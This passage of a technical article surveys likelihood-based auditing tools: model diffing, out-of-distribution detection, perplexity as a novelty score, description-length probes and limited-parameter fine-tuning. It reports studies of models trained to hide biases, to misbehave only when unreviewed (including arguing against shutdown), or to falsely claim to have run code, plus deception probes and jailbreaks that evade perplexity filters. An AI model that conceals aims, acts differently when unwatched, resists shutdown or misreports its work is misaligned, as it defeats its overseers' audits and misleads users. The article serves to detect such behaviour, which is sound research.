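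Their explanation is that all the training documents share a subject, so a model can reduce its loss by favouring that subject in every context. Adding one ordinary document for every ten of these greatly reduced the traces. In some models it also weakened the false beliefs that the training was meant to instil. Broad post-training for chat left few or no readable traces.

Diff Mining's results with mixed data partly answer this objection, but those tests used one small Qwen model and one subject. The model with 52 biases is more realistic because its developers trained it to conceal them, but every bias concerned AI reward models, and "AI" was the top token. A commercial chatbot's training has far more aims, and many of the tokens it promotes will reflect ordinary changes in style. Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026) used KL divergence to find the tokens where two models' predictions differed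 most, and the differences were mainly in formatting (*Simple LLM Baselines Are Competitive for Model Diffing*).

Kempf and colleagues also studied a model trained to assume that its user is a woman. Two methods that compared only the models' written replies missed this assumption because it never appeared in the replies to their sample of ordinary prompts. Diff Mining might do better, since it can detect changes in tokens that the model never writes. It would probably need reference text in which the user's gender makes a difference.

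### When there is no clean reference

Diff Mining needs the original model, or at least its next-token probabilities, and both models must use the same vocabulary. Many companies don't release the original, and some services return probabilities for only the top few tokens.

An earlier version of the model may be good enough for the comparison if the hidden aim is narrow. Minder and colleagues compared fine-tuned chatbots with the base models from before any chat training, and their agent identified the aims about as well as it did when the comparison used the chatbots from just before fine-tuning. However, the changes from chat training could easily hide a subtler aim.

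When no base model is available, the suspect model can also serve as its own reference. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* describes a method that amplifies the logit differences between a fine-tuned model and a reference during generation, which brings out tokens the model would normally be very unlikely to choose. Without a base model, the reference is the same model given a prompt about safety. The method still worked on AuditBench, a set of 56 models with 14 kinds of planted behaviour. But if a behaviour is equally likely with and without the safety prompt, the subtraction will cancel it out.

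A reference model can also have learned what the auditor is looking for. If the reference in the first example had memorised the customer's phone number too, both models would assign the record a surprisal of 12 bits, and the ratio would fall from 48 bits to zero, the same as for the stranger's record. The auditor could still tell the two records apart by their raw surprisals, 12 bits and 60 bits, so these are worth keeping along with the ratio.

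## Scoring novelty and spotting unfamiliar inputs

A safety system may need to recognise inputs unlike a model's training data, since the model is more likely to fail on those. Researchers call this out-of-distribution detection. *AP-OOD* (Hofmann, Huber and colleagues, 2026) cites a summariser trained on BBC news that commonly responded to CNN articles with "All images are copyrighted". A system that recognised such articles as unfamiliar could send them to a person for review.

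In 1994, Christopher Bishop proposed using low likelihood to detect unfamiliar inputs. A generative model learns which inputs are probable in its training data, so it should give unfamiliar inputs a low probability. For years the main obstacle seemed to be that models of images and sound weren't accurate enough, but when better models arrived, the test failed in a way few people expected.

### House numbers and photographs

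In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) trained an image model called Glow on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles. They used it to score pictures of house numbers, which were not in its training data. They also trained a second model on pictures of clothing and tested it on handwritten digits.

| Training images | Test images | Surprisal per colour or grey value |
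|---|---|---|
| Animals and vehicles | New pictures of the same kind | 3.46 bits |
| Animals and vehicles | House numbers | 2.39 bits |
| Clothing | New pictures of the same kind | 2.96 bits |
| Clothing | Handwritten digits | 1.83 bits |

Both models assigned higher likelihoods to the unfamiliar pictures. Over the 3,072 values in each colour picture, a house number took about 3,300 fewer bits in total than a new photograph of the familiar kind. Two other types of image model behaved the same way. The pattern was present throughout training, so stopping early wouldn't have helped. However, a model trained on house numbers did not assign higher likelihoods to photographs of animals and vehicles. *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection* (2021) notes that the failure is most common when the unfamiliar data is simpler than the training data.

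### Typical sets

The coin that lands heads 90% of the time suggests one explanation. All heads is its most probable sequence of 100 tosses, but it almost never occurs. Any particular sequence with ten tails is about 3.5 billion times less probable, but there are about 17 trillion such sequences, so getting ten tails in some order is nearly 5,000 times as likely as getting no tails.

The typical set contains the sequences whose average surprisal is close to the source's entropy:

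|average surprisal per toss − entropy| ≤ ε

where ε is a small margin. This coin has an entropy of 0.47 bits per toss, while 100 heads average only 0.15 bits. With a margin of 0.1 bits, the typical set contains every sequence with 7 to 13 tails. About 76% of 100-toss sequences fall inside it, and for 1,000 tosses the same margin covers about 99.9%. The all-heads sequence is always outside.

In a second paper, *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (2019), Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues suggested that images work the same way. A simple model that adds random noise to a plain grey picture gives that picture the highest likelihood but almost never produces it. Similarly, the model trained on animals and vehicles never generated anything like a house number.

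They therefore proposed flagging inputs whose surprisal is too low, as well as those whose surprisal is too high. Their test averages the surprisals of a batch of inputs and measures how far that average is from the average for the training data. It flags the batch if this distance is greater than it is for 99% of batches of familiar images held back from training.

| Model and training images | Unfamiliar images | Batches of 2 flagged | Batches of 10 flagged | Batches of 25 flagged |
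|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glow, animals and vehicles | House numbers | 42% | 100% | 100% |
| Glow, clothing | Handwritten digits | 14% | 100% | 100% |
| Glow, ImageNet (varied photographs) | Animals and vehicles | 2% | 20% | 74% |
| PixelCNN, clothing | Printed letters | 1% | 1% | 1% |

The test also flagged between 1% and 5% of familiar batches, so it failed to detect the printed letters. Their likelihoods overlapped almost perfectly with those of the clothing, so no threshold could separate the two groups. Another problem for a chatbot is that the test requires batches, while a chatbot has to decide about one prompt at a time and can't assume that the next nine will be of the same kind.

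### Correcting for complexity

In *Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models*, Serrà, Álvarez and colleagues (2019) looked for what unfamiliar images had in common when models gave them unexpectedly high likelihoods. They averaged random noise over larger and larger blocks until the whole picture was one colour, and found that its likelihood rose at each step. Across 12 image collections, likelihood fell consistently as compressed file size rose, with a correlation below −0.9 for models trained on CIFAR-10. The relationship was so consistent that an ordinary image compressor would have detected unfamiliar pictures about as accurately as the model did.

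Their remedy is to subtract the compressed size:

unfamiliarity = surprisal under the model − size after compression

A picture of a house number has low surprisal, but it also compresses well, so the subtraction removes its advantage. A photograph of a horse has higher surprisal but compresses poorly, and a model trained on horses should need far fewer bits to encode it than the compressor does. The table gives the AUROC for a Glow model trained on CIFAR-10.

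| Unfamiliar images | Surprisal alone | After subtracting compressed size |
|---|---|---|
| Plain colours | 0.02 | 1.00 |
| House numbers | 0.08 | 0.95 |
| Traffic signs | 0.61 | 0.93 |
| Similar photographs (CIFAR-100) | 0.58 | 0.74 |

The compressor acts as a reference model, as zlib does in tests for memorised text. Ren and colleagues (2019) instead used a second image model as their reference, training it on randomly altered copies of the training pictures so that it would learn the backgrounds but not the objects. *Likelihood-based Out-of-Distribution Detection with Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (2023) extends the complexity correction to diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise. The correction doesn't always help. Serrà and colleagues found that, with a different image model, it lowered the AUROC on one set of varied photographs from 0.64 to 0.59.

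### Why a perfect model would not settle the matter

Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, argue that the problem these repairs address would remain even if models were perfectly accurate. Image models assign probability densities, and a density depends on how someone chose to record the data.

For example, the same square can have different densities, both correct, depending on whether a database records its side or its area. If the sides are equally likely to be any length from 0 to 1 metre, every square has the same density when the database records sides, so none looks unusual. When it records areas, the small ones are packed more closely together, so a square with a side of 10 centimetres has nine times the density of one with a side of 90 centimetres.

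Le Lan and Dinh prove that a suitable change of representation can give each input any chosen density, including a high density for anomalies. This also affects typicality tests, because they use the same densities. In another example, which uses ordinary pixels, a few white pixels stand out against a nearly black image. The black pixels are far more common but cover 1,000 times as many shades, so black and white have the same density. A density test flags only a particular dark grey that doesn't stand out.

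The proof doesn't carry over directly to text, as the paper acknowledges. A string of tokens has a probability rather than a density, and recoding the string doesn't change it. But someone has to decide which strings count as the same input. Suppose one request in 1,000 asks for a refund, in any of 1,024 equally likely wordings, and one in 100,000 is a legal notice with a single standard wording. Each refund request has a surprisal of about 20 bits, and the legal notice has about 17. Even with perfect probabilities, a detector that uses surprisal would rate a refund request as more unusual than the legal notice.

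The ratio of two models' densities avoids the problem with single densities, because changing the representation multiplies both by the same factor. But the designer has to supply the second distribution, which is in effect a guess about what anomalies look like. Le Lan and Dinh think it is better to make that guess openly. This seems right, and it means that no likelihood score can be guaranteed to catch every kind of anomaly.

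### Results with language models

Likelihood tracks how familiar the wording is. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) checked this using OLMo, whose training data is public, and found that statements with low perplexity tended to contain word sequences that were common in that data.

Perplexity is less reliable for detecting inputs unlike a model's training data. Hofmann and colleagues trained a summariser on BBC articles, gave it four kinds of unfamiliar text, and measured the perplexity of the summaries it wrote. The average AUROC for detecting unfamiliar text was 0.64. It was 0.83 on Reddit posts but only 0.42 on articles from CNN and the Daily Mail, whose summaries tended to have slightly lower perplexity than those of BBC articles. Stock replies like "All images are copyrighted" may be part of the reason, since a model that has learned to produce a fixed sentence will assign it low perplexity.

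The paper's own method, AP-OOD, averaged 0.96 on the same summaries. It uses embeddings, the lists of numbers a model uses to represent each token internally, and measures how far they are from those of the training texts. A plain average over tokens, as in perplexity, can hide an anomaly in part of the text, so AP-OOD learns which tokens to emphasise.

Likelihood is better at identifying unfamiliar inputs when it is compared with a suitable reference. In *Your Finetuned Large Language Model is Already a Powerful Out-of-distribution Detector*, Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2024) take the ratio of an input's likelihood under a model fine-tuned for a particular job to its likelihood under the original general model. Fine-tuning should raise the probability of questions that belong to the job, but not of unrelated ones. They found the ratio effective, including for spotting off-topic questions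 sent to a specialised question-answering system. The method requires running both models, and its accuracy is limited by how well the general model covers the inputs it receives.

Some prompt guards measure typicality without using likelihood. *Trust The Typical* (Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues, 2026) describes a guard that learns only from about 40,000 harmless prompts and flags any prompt whose embedding has too few harmless neighbours. When set to catch 95% of the offensive posts in the OffensEval benchmark, it wrongly flagged 2.0% of safe prompts, compared with 75.2% for the best existing guard.

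That comparison may overstate how well the method works. The safe prompts were instructions to chatbots, while OffensEval consists of tweets, so a detector could do well by recognising tweets. Testing it on harmless tweets would show how much of the result depends on style. But Ganguly and colleagues also report 75% fewer wrongful refusals than with traditional methods on an over-refusal benchmark, which suggests that the guard learned more than style. They assume that harmful prompts must differ from natural language, and the human-written jailbreaks that pass every perplexity filter are evidence against that.

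### Perplexity and scientific breakthroughs

Unfamiliar inputs can cause errors, but they can also be valuable, and some researchers use perplexity to look for new ideas. In *Language Model Perplexity Predicts Scientific Surprise and Transformative Impact*, Zhang and Evans (2025) scored the abstracts of more than two million papers with five open models: two sizes of OLMo, Llama-3-8B, DeepSeek-LLM-7B and GPT-2. They tested each model only on papers published after its training data ended, so it couldn't have memorised them.

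They then looked up 33 papers from three lists of the breakthroughs of 2024, and asked 11 scientists to name papers that had surprised them. These are the average perplexities under Llama-3-8B:

| Papers | Mean perplexity |
|---|---|
| Nominated as surprising by scientists | 13.20 |
| *Nature*'s 10 | 12.25 |
| *Chemical & Engineering News* list | 12.19 |
| Retracted research articles | 12.09 |
| *Physics World* top 10 | 11.02 |
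| All original research articles | 9.15 |

The breakthroughs score above average, and the difference is statistically significant with every model tested. But retracted papers score about as high. The average for *Nature*'s 10 falls in the top 17.8% of the 1.78 million papers in the natural and social sciences. Roughly 318,000 papers scored at least that high, so using perplexity to look for the next breakthrough would leave too many papers to read.

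Perplexity's links with a paper's later reception are also weak or mixed. A one-unit rise in log perplexity was associated with odds at least 1.72 times higher of appearing in the most prestigious 5% of journals, and at least 1.65 times higher for the least prestigious 5%. In the arts and humanities, however, high perplexity was associated with a drop of more than two-thirds in the odds of publication in a top journal. Among 8,005 conference papers, the correlation with reviewers' average rating was as low as 0.03 for one of the models. Within the top journals, papers with higher perplexity received fewer citations. Zhang and Evans interpret this as a sign that new ideas need time to win acceptance, but the main dataset begins in April 2023, which is too recent to measure long-term influence.

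#### Ideas or wording?

Zhang and Evans argue that perplexity reflects the ideas in an abstract rather than its phrasing. Their evidence is that replacing up to ten words per abstract with synonyms changed the perplexity by less than half a standard deviation. But half a standard deviation is not obviously small, because the breakthrough lists would be only about 0.7 to 0.9 standard deviations above average if the scores followed a bell curve.

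The size of the gap between *Nature*'s 10 and ordinary research articles also suggests that it comes from wording. The gap is roughly 0.4 bits per token, or 100 bits over a 250-token abstract. A surprising claim in plain language would add much less. For a model trained before the discovery that bacteria cause most stomach ulcers, the word "bacteria" in that claim might have a surprisal of 15 bits, where an expected word would have 3. The extra 12 bits would raise the abstract's average by only 0.05 bits per token. A gap eight times as large probably comes from unusual vocabulary throughout the text, which may accompany a new idea but is distinct from it.

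### New metaphors and rare words

Metaphors offer a more controlled test, because people can rate the novelty of a single word. Two studies from 2026 used a collection of 15,155 metaphorical words in English texts that crowd workers had rated for novelty. One of the more novel examples is "arrested" in "The arrested water shone and danced".

Momen, Sitter and colleagues (2026) computed surprisal with 16 models in *Surprisal and Metaphor Novelty Judgments*. The best correlation with the novelty ratings was 0.42, or 0.50 when they first showed the model the whole sentence with the word blanked out. They also tested pairs of sentences that two linguists had written around the same word, one with a conventional metaphor and the other with a novel metaphor. The table shows how well ordinary surprisal separated the two.

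| Model | AUROC, words in real texts | AUROC, same word in both sentences |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, smallest | 0.82 | 0.64 |
| GPT-2, largest | 0.78 | 0.71 |
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion parameters | 0.80 | 0.69 |
| Qwen2.5, 14 billion parameters | 0.74 | 0.75 |

Larger models did worse on real texts but better on the matched pairs. Momen and colleagues suspect that word frequency explains the difference. In real texts, novel metaphors tend to use rare words, and a small model's surprisal depends heavily on how rare a word is. The matched pairs remove this frequency difference, leaving only how well the word fits its context, which larger models measure better.

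In *The Frequency Confound in Language-Model Surprisal and Metaphor Novelty*, Momen and Zarrieß (2026) tested this explanation with eight sizes of Pythia and 154 checkpoints saved while training the smallest. A count of how common each word is in English had a rank correlation of 0.66 with the novelty ratings, higher than surprisal had at any model size or checkpoint. Surprisal's correlation peaked at 0.62 after only 128 training steps, then fell to 0.45 as training continued. At that peak, surprisal had a correlation of 0.95 with word frequency in the training data, so the model had learned little more than which words are rare.

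The matched pairs show that surprisal carries some information beyond frequency, but they don't test whether it separates novelty from nonsense. The linguists had also written a meaningless sentence for each word, which Momen and colleagues left out. They cite an earlier study of the language model BERT in which novel metaphors had low probabilities but were hard to distinguish from nonsensical ones. Another reason for caution is that a novelty score depends on improbable words, where Buxó-Lugo and colleagues found that the models' predictions matched human sentence completions least.

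### New, rare, badly written or false

A text can have a high surprisal for several reasons, and each needs a different check.

| Reason | Example | Possible check |
|---|---|---|
| New | A metaphor nobody has used before | Search earlier texts for the same idea |
| Rare | An uncommon surname | Look up the word's frequency |
| Badly written | "This film is goodd" | Correct the mistakes and score it again |
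| False | "Paris is the capital of Italy" | Compare it with a reliable source |

These differences matter for two safety tasks that seem to need a novelty score, but none of the studies of papers or metaphors tested surprisal on either task.

The first is red-teaming, in which testers write prompts to provoke bad behaviour before an attacker does. Testers with thousands of candidate prompts want ones unlike those they have already tried. Choosing the prompts with the highest surprisal would favour gibberish, obscure names and misspellings. It would rank an old attack translated into Latin above a new kind of deception in everyday English. Testers could instead fine-tune a model on the earlier prompts and compare it with the original, as Zhang and colleagues do for off-topic questions. This would at least measure novelty relative to those prompts. Testers would still need to run the selected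 prompts, since an unusual prompt is useful only if it reveals a new failure.

The second task is judging whether a chatbot's answer gives someone dangerous knowledge they didn't already have. Surprisal can be misleading here. If the measuring model has memorised a hazardous procedure, the correct steps will have low surprisal, even if they are new to the person asking. A mistake in the procedure would raise the surprisal while making the answer less useful. The relevant quantity is usable information, which depends on the reader. A safety team could estimate it by giving people a harmless task that needs similar skills and comparing how well they do with and without the chatbot's help.

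## Description-length probes of a model's internal states

Researchers can also use likelihood to study what a model's internal states encode. A model represents each word or passage internally as a list of numbers. Researchers train a small classifier, called a probe, to predict a label from these numbers, such as whether a word is a noun or whether a biography describes a woman. They then measure the surprisal of the correct labels under the probe, rather than the surprisal of the text under the model.

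### Why a probe's accuracy misleads

Researchers often treat a probe's accuracy as a measure of how well the model encodes a property. In 2019, John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed testing this with control tasks. They gave every word in the vocabulary a random part-of-speech tag and kept it fixed wherever the word appeared, so "cat" might always be tagged as a verb. Because the tags are random, a probe can only get them right by memorising which word has which tag.

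In *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, Voita and Titov (2020) ran this test on ELMo, a 2018 language model whose lowest layer represents each word without its context. A probe of that layer got 93.7% of the real grammatical tags right and 96.3% of the random ones, so accuracy alone would suggest that the layer encodes the random tags better.

Probes also do well on networks that have learned very little. In another test, Voita and Titov replaced all of ELMo's weights above the lowest layer with random ones. The probe's accuracy on real tags fell only from 97.8% to 95.7%. A random network still passes on each word's identity and mixes in information about its neighbours, and a flexible probe can learn the rest from the labels.

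### Two ways to count the bits

Voita and Titov suggest measuring the labels' description length instead. Suppose Alice has a set of representations and their labels, while Bob has only the representations. Alice can train a probe and use its probabilities to send the labels by arithmetic coding, which takes −log₂ p(label | representation) bits per label. Bob needs the probe to decode them, so the total description length has to include the bits needed to convey the probe. Otherwise, a large enough probe could memorise every label and bring the total close to zero by moving all the information into its weights.

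#### The variational code

The most direct solution is a two-part code, in which Alice sends the weights and then the labels. Sending every weight at full precision would be wasteful, because small changes to most weights barely affect the predictions. The variational code avoids this by learning a probability distribution over the weights, β, instead of a single value for each. Alice and Bob also agree beforehand on a prior distribution, α. The cost is

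variational code length = KL(β ‖ α) + average surprisal of the labels, with weights drawn from β

Suppose the prior makes a weight equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. If β is spread evenly over a stretch 1/8 wide, the KL divergence is log₂ 8, or 3 bits. If the stretch is only 1/1,024 wide, the divergence is 10 bits. If β is spread evenly over the whole range, the divergence is 0.

Alice still has to send exact weights, which takes more bits than the KL divergence. But she picks the weights at random from β, and the random bits she uses to pick them can carry part of another message, as in the four-token example of steganography. Once Bob has the labels, he can work out β and recover that part of the message. The KL divergence is the average number of bits Alice sends for the weights, minus the bits Bob recovers this way.

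#### The online code

The online code never sends the weights at all:

1. Alice sends a small first block of labels without a probe. With K possible labels, each costs log₂ K bits.
2. Alice and Bob each train the same probe on the labels Bob has received, using the same starting weights and random seed.
3. Alice uses that probe to send a larger block.
4. They retrain on everything sent so far and repeat until Bob has all the labels.

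online code length = t₁ log₂ K + Σ −log₂ p(later label | representation, probe trained on earlier blocks)

Here t₁ is the number of labels in the first block. The probe adds to the description length through its poor predictions in the early blocks, before it has seen many examples.

Suppose Alice has 1,000 labels with two possible values. Probe A reads one layer of a model and probe B reads another.

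| Labels sent | Probe A | Probe B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 100 (no probe yet) | 100 bits | 100 bits |
| 101 to 200 | 60 bits | 95 bits |
| 201 to 400 | 80 bits | 140 bits |
| 401 to 1,000 | 120 bits | 120 bits |
| Total | 360 bits | 455 bits |

Both probes end with a loss of 0.2 bits per label, so the two layers look equal by final loss alone. The description length is 95 bits shorter for the first layer because its probe needed fewer examples. If Bob had been given a finished probe with that loss, sending him the labels would have taken 200 bits. Voita and Titov treat the remainder, 160 bits for A and 255 for B, as the number of bits needed to describe the probe.

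### Real tags, random tags and random networks

In the control-task experiment, the probe's training set had about 950,000 words and 45 possible tags. The table gives the online code length in kilobits.

| ELMo layer | Accuracy, real tags | Accuracy, random tags | Code length, real tags | Code length, random tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (words without context) | 93.7% | 96.3% | 173 | 302 |
| 1 | 97.5% | 91.9% | 96 | 515 |
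| 2 | 97.3% | 89.4% | 115 | 717 |

The random tags took more bits to encode at every layer, including layer 0, where comparing accuracies led to the wrong conclusion. The variational code gave similar results, with code lengths ranging from 85 kilobits for the real tags at layer 1 to 612 for the random tags at layer 2. It also removes neurons that the probe doesn't need. At layer 1, the probe's two hidden layers began with 1,000 neurons each and shrank to 55 and 35 for the real tags, but to 272 and 260 for the random ones.

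Description length was also more stable than accuracy. The accuracies of layers 1 and 2 were so close that changing the random seed could reverse their order, while their description lengths stayed well apart. Across ten sizes and shapes of probe, accuracy at layer 0 was higher for the random tags than for the real ones eight times, but description length was never shorter for the random tags.

The benefit of measuring code length is less clear for random networks than for the control tasks, which are much better evidence for the method. Labelling parts of speech took 192 kilobits with the trained network's first layer and 294 with the random network's, or 53% more. But accuracy also fell from 97.8% to 95.7%, so the error rate nearly doubled, from 2.2% to 4.3%. For named entities, both the errors and the code length rose by about 30%. Comparing error rates would therefore have revealed these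 differences without counting bits.

### Checking whether information was removed

A company might want its model for screening job applications to ignore gender. Testing the model's decisions can miss gender information that remains in its internal states and could affect a later use. A probe can check for this information directly, because removing it should make gender labels harder to predict from those states and the description of the labels longer.

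In *Adversarial Scrubbing of Demographic Information for Text Classification*, Basu Roy Chowdhury, Ghosh and colleagues (2021) trained a network to "scrub" BERT representations, keeping them useful for a main task while making an adversarial classifier fail to predict a protected attribute. They then trained new probes on the scrubbed representations, which is essential because the scrubber may learn to defeat only the classifier used in its training. One version of the training pushed that classifier towards predicting the opposite gender, which left the information intact for any classifier that reversed the answer.

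| Representation | F1, gender in biographies | Description length | F1, race of tweet authors | Description length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original BERT | 99.2 | 27.6 | 74.3 | 242.6 |
| Fine-tuned for the main task only | 62.3 | 448.9 | 81.7 | 176.2 |
| Scrubbed | 57.1 | 449.5 | 58.2 | 290.6 |

Guessing would give an F1 of 50. Fine-tuning BERT to identify occupations hid most of the gender information without any scrubbing, but fine-tuning it to classify tweet sentiment made race easier to extract. Scrubbing hid much, but not all, of the information about race.

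If these lengths are in kilobits, like Voita and Titov's, a length of 449.5 for about 257,000 training biographies is 1.75 bits per label. Alice could send a two-valued label in 1 bit without a probe. A longer code suggests that the probe was confidently wrong about many labels, so the excess reflects its overconfidence more than the absence of information. This may be why scrubbing the fine-tuned biographies lowered F1 by five points but barely changed the description length. An auditor should treat any length above the no-probe length as "nothing found by this probe" and check F1 as well.

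Zakizadeh and Pilehvar (2025), in *Gender Encoding Patterns in Pretrained Language Model Representations*, used the online code to test several methods of reducing gender bias. They report compression, the no-probe cost divided by the online code length, so a higher number means that gender is easier to read. (The paper's printed formula has the ratio the other way up, but its results fit this definition.) These are the figures for the final layer of BERT-large, along with scores on DiFair, a benchmark of gender neutrality where 100 is best:

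| Model | DiFair score | Compression | Bits per gender label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 58.7 | 23.08 | 0.043 |
| Retrained on gender-balanced text from the start | 84.3 | 11.98 | 0.083 |
| Given the same kind of text after training | 84.6 | 20.34 | 0.049 |

The two treatments look equally good on the benchmark but have very different effects inside the model. Even the better one removed very little. It halved the compression, but the probe still needed only 0.083 bits per label, about what a well-calibrated probe would need if it were right 99% of the time. In BERT-base, one treatment even raised compression slightly, from 23.47 to 24.63.

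### Comparing explanations

Description length can also test whether an explanation of a model's behaviour is informative. *Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models* (Sun, Atanasova and colleagues, 2025) studied tools that highlight the words a model relied on. Models were given passages that contradicted what they had learned in training, such as a claim that a Welsh football club has its headquarters in Ankara, and answered either from the passage or from memory. A probe then tried to predict which source each answer came from, using only the five highest importance scores in the passage. An explanation was more informative if the online code needed fewer bits per answer.

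Sun and colleagues tested four tools on five models. A related score, based on mutual information, showed the same trends as the description length and is easier to interpret. They added the description length because mutual information doesn't penalise a complicated relationship and is prone to overfitting. The best tool, which masks each word and measures the effect, removed about 20% of the uncertainty about the source of the answer in half of the cases. Two widely used tools, based on gradients and attention, removed about 9%.

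Description length doesn't always lead to a different conclusion than F1. In *SocioProbe*, Lauscher, Bianchi and colleagues (2022) tested how well language models encode the gender and age of a text's writer, and found consistent trends with both measures, which makes the result more credible.

For deception, researchers have tended to report detection rates rather than description lengths. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) reproduces an earlier probe for deceptive role-play in a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. The probe had an AUROC of 0.963 and caught 86.7% of the deceptive responses at a 1% false-positive rate. Detection rates suit a monitor, which has to classify one response at a time, while a description length summarises a whole labelled collection. Description length would be more useful earlier, for choosing which layer to monitor. It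 wouldn't show whether the probe had learned to recognise deception or only role-play, since a probe could easily separate the examples by recognising either one.

### How little training brings out a hidden behaviour

The online code works for training a whole model as well as a probe. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, use it to ask whether fine-tuning teaches a model something new or brings out an ability it already had. The difference matters for safety because someone with little data or computing power may be able to bring out a dangerous ability that the model already has. They define

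excess description length = online code length − number of labels × final loss on new examples

In the earlier example, the excess is 360 − 200 = 160 bits for probe A and 255 bits for probe B. It estimates how much the model learned about new examples from the training labels. If the labels are pure noise, the expected excess is zero no matter how much the model is trained.

Bringing out an existing ability should take few bits, because the examples only have to show which ability to use. A model that can already add might answer "What is 2 + 2?" with "4" or with "a simple addition problem", and one example can settle which reply is wanted. Teaching arithmetic from scratch takes far more bits. Donoway and colleagues report that fine-tuning a limited set of weights starts to fall behind full fine-tuning at about 0.01 to 0.1 bits per trainable weight when the ability exists, and at more than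 1 bit when it doesn't. Teaching a model a related skill first lowered this threshold by a factor of 10 to 100. A model may also have to learn the answer format, which can look like learning the ability, so Donoway and colleagues recommend scoring only the answers themselves.

Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, apply a similar idea to behaviour that a model can produce but rarely does. An auditor fine-tunes the model on blatant examples of a suspected behaviour, but lets training change only a random fraction of the trainable weights. A model that already has the behaviour somewhere should pick it up more readily. The score is

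recovered elicitability = behaviour score with limited weights / behaviour score with all weights

where another language model judges how strongly the replies show the behaviour.

Their first test used five small Qwen models, each trained to misbehave only when told that nobody would review its replies. For example, one omitted obvious dangers and another argued against being shut down. Ten existing attacks brought out the behaviour about as often in these models as in matched models without it. Fine-tuning 5% of the weights on 450 examples distinguished the two models in every pair. The fraction matters because neither model learns anything if too few weights are trained, and both learn the behaviour if too many are.

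The method also worked on seven models from AuditBench when the examples were only related to the hidden behaviour. For a model trained to be sceptical of AI regulation, the examples dismissed safety checks and called for rapid deployment.

Kane and colleagues also tried the method on behaviours that nobody had planted. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B sometimes claims to have run code when it can't. With 5% of the weights, recovered elicitability was 0.64 for this behaviour and 0.00 for both lashing out at users and recommending hard drugs. That comparison may be too easy, because safety training probably works directly against anger and drug advice, which would slow learning whether or not either behaviour was hidden. A test on Gemma 3 27B, which is known to express distress in long conversations, is more convincing. Gemma needed fewer weights to learn to express distress than to learn to reply in Greek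 or mention birds in nearly every sentence.

Limited-parameter fine-tuning, like description-length methods, is based on the idea that bringing out something already present should take only a small change. Restricting the weights resembles limiting the first part of a two-part code. But the method doesn't count bits. The five per cent cap limits how many weights can change, not how much information each one absorbs, and the score comes from a judge rather than a loss. An auditor could check whether the two measures agree by recording the surprisal of each training example before the model learns from it, then calculating the excess description length from the same run.

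To use limited-parameter fine-tuning, the auditor also has to suspect the behaviour first. The method doesn't show what triggers the behaviour, and Kane and colleagues haven't measured its false-positive rate. Diff Mining looks for clues to training aims without needing a suspected behaviour.

### Objections to probing

#### A representation adds no information

Tiago Pimentel and colleagues argued in 2020 that a representation can't contain more information about a label than the text it came from. A model computes the representation from the text, and in Shannon's theory processing can't add information:

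I(label; representation) ≤ I(label; text)

If so, the text is always at least as informative as any layer, and measuring how much information about grammar a layer contains reveals little about the model.

This is right about Shannon's measure, but description length also includes the bits needed to learn a rule for predicting the labels. Voita and Titov show that mutual information only limits how many bits a probe can save on the labels themselves. A model can reduce the bits needed for the rule by doing computation that a small probe couldn't do, just as decrypting a message restores its usable information. The random ELMo's orthonormal matrices only rotate the numbers they receive, which discards no information, although other steps in the network may lose a little. Yet describing the part-of-speech labels takes 53% more bits with the random ELMo than with the trained one.

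On this reply, a short description shows only that a layer represents the property in a form this kind of probe can learn easily, not that the model learned the property. Researchers therefore still need to compare the result with one from the text, the lowest layer or an untrained network. Zakizadeh and Pilehvar found that in some layers gender was easier to read from an untrained network than from the trained one.

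#### The ranking depends on the data and the probe

William Whitney and colleagues pointed out in 2021 that the size of the dataset can affect which representation looks best. Suppose the earlier example continues for another 9,000 labels. Probe A stays at 0.2 bits per label, but probe B improves to 0.15 with the extra training examples.

| | Probe A | Probe B |
|---|---|---|
| First 1,000 labels | 360 bits | 455 bits |
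| All 10,000 labels | 2,160 bits | 1,805 bits |
| Excess description length, all 10,000 | 160 bits | 305 bits |

A has the shorter description length with 1,000 labels, but B does with 10,000. Whitney and colleagues propose surplus description length, which subtracts the lowest loss that any probe of the chosen kind could achieve. That loss is usually unknown, so Donoway and colleagues subtract the loss that training actually reached. This stops A's figure from growing with the dataset, but it also leaves out B's better final predictions. It is probably best to report the whole learning curve, or at least the final loss alongside the description length.

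Dependence on the choice of probe is harder to avoid because, as with V-information, the choice helps define what is being measured. Voita and Titov's results were stable across ten settings, but all ten used small networks with one or two hidden layers, so this is little evidence about very different probes. To find out whether a hiring classifier could exploit gender, an auditor should use a probe at least as capable as that classifier, because a weak probe could make poorly hidden information look absent.

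#### Easy to read does not mean used

A model may carry information that has no effect on its output. The usual test is to remove the information and see whether the output changes, as Anand and colleagues did when they removed assistant style from models' activations. Yanai Elazar and colleagues ran this test on grammatical properties in 2021 and found that a probe's accuracy at detecting a property didn't predict how much the model relied on it.

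Zakizadeh and Pilehvar cite a 2022 study by Hadas Orgad and colleagues in which description length tracked biased behaviour more closely than other internal measures of bias did. Zakizadeh and Pilehvar themselves found that fine-tuning models to identify occupations greatly reduced the gender information in the models' representations. They suggest, however, that much of the remaining bias may come from the classifier on top, and a probe of the layers below can't detect bias that arises there.

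This objection matters less for checks on whether information has been erased. An auditor who wants to know whether a later system could use gender doesn't need to show that the current system uses it.

### Structure and noise

A two-part code also separates the learnable structure in a dataset from the random noise. To send 1,000 tosses of the coin that lands heads 90% of the time, Alice needs about 5 bits to state the bias precisely enough to be useful, which is the structure, and then about 469 bits to send the tosses, which is the noise. For 1,000 tosses of a fair coin, the noise rises to 1,000 bits and there is even less structure to describe.

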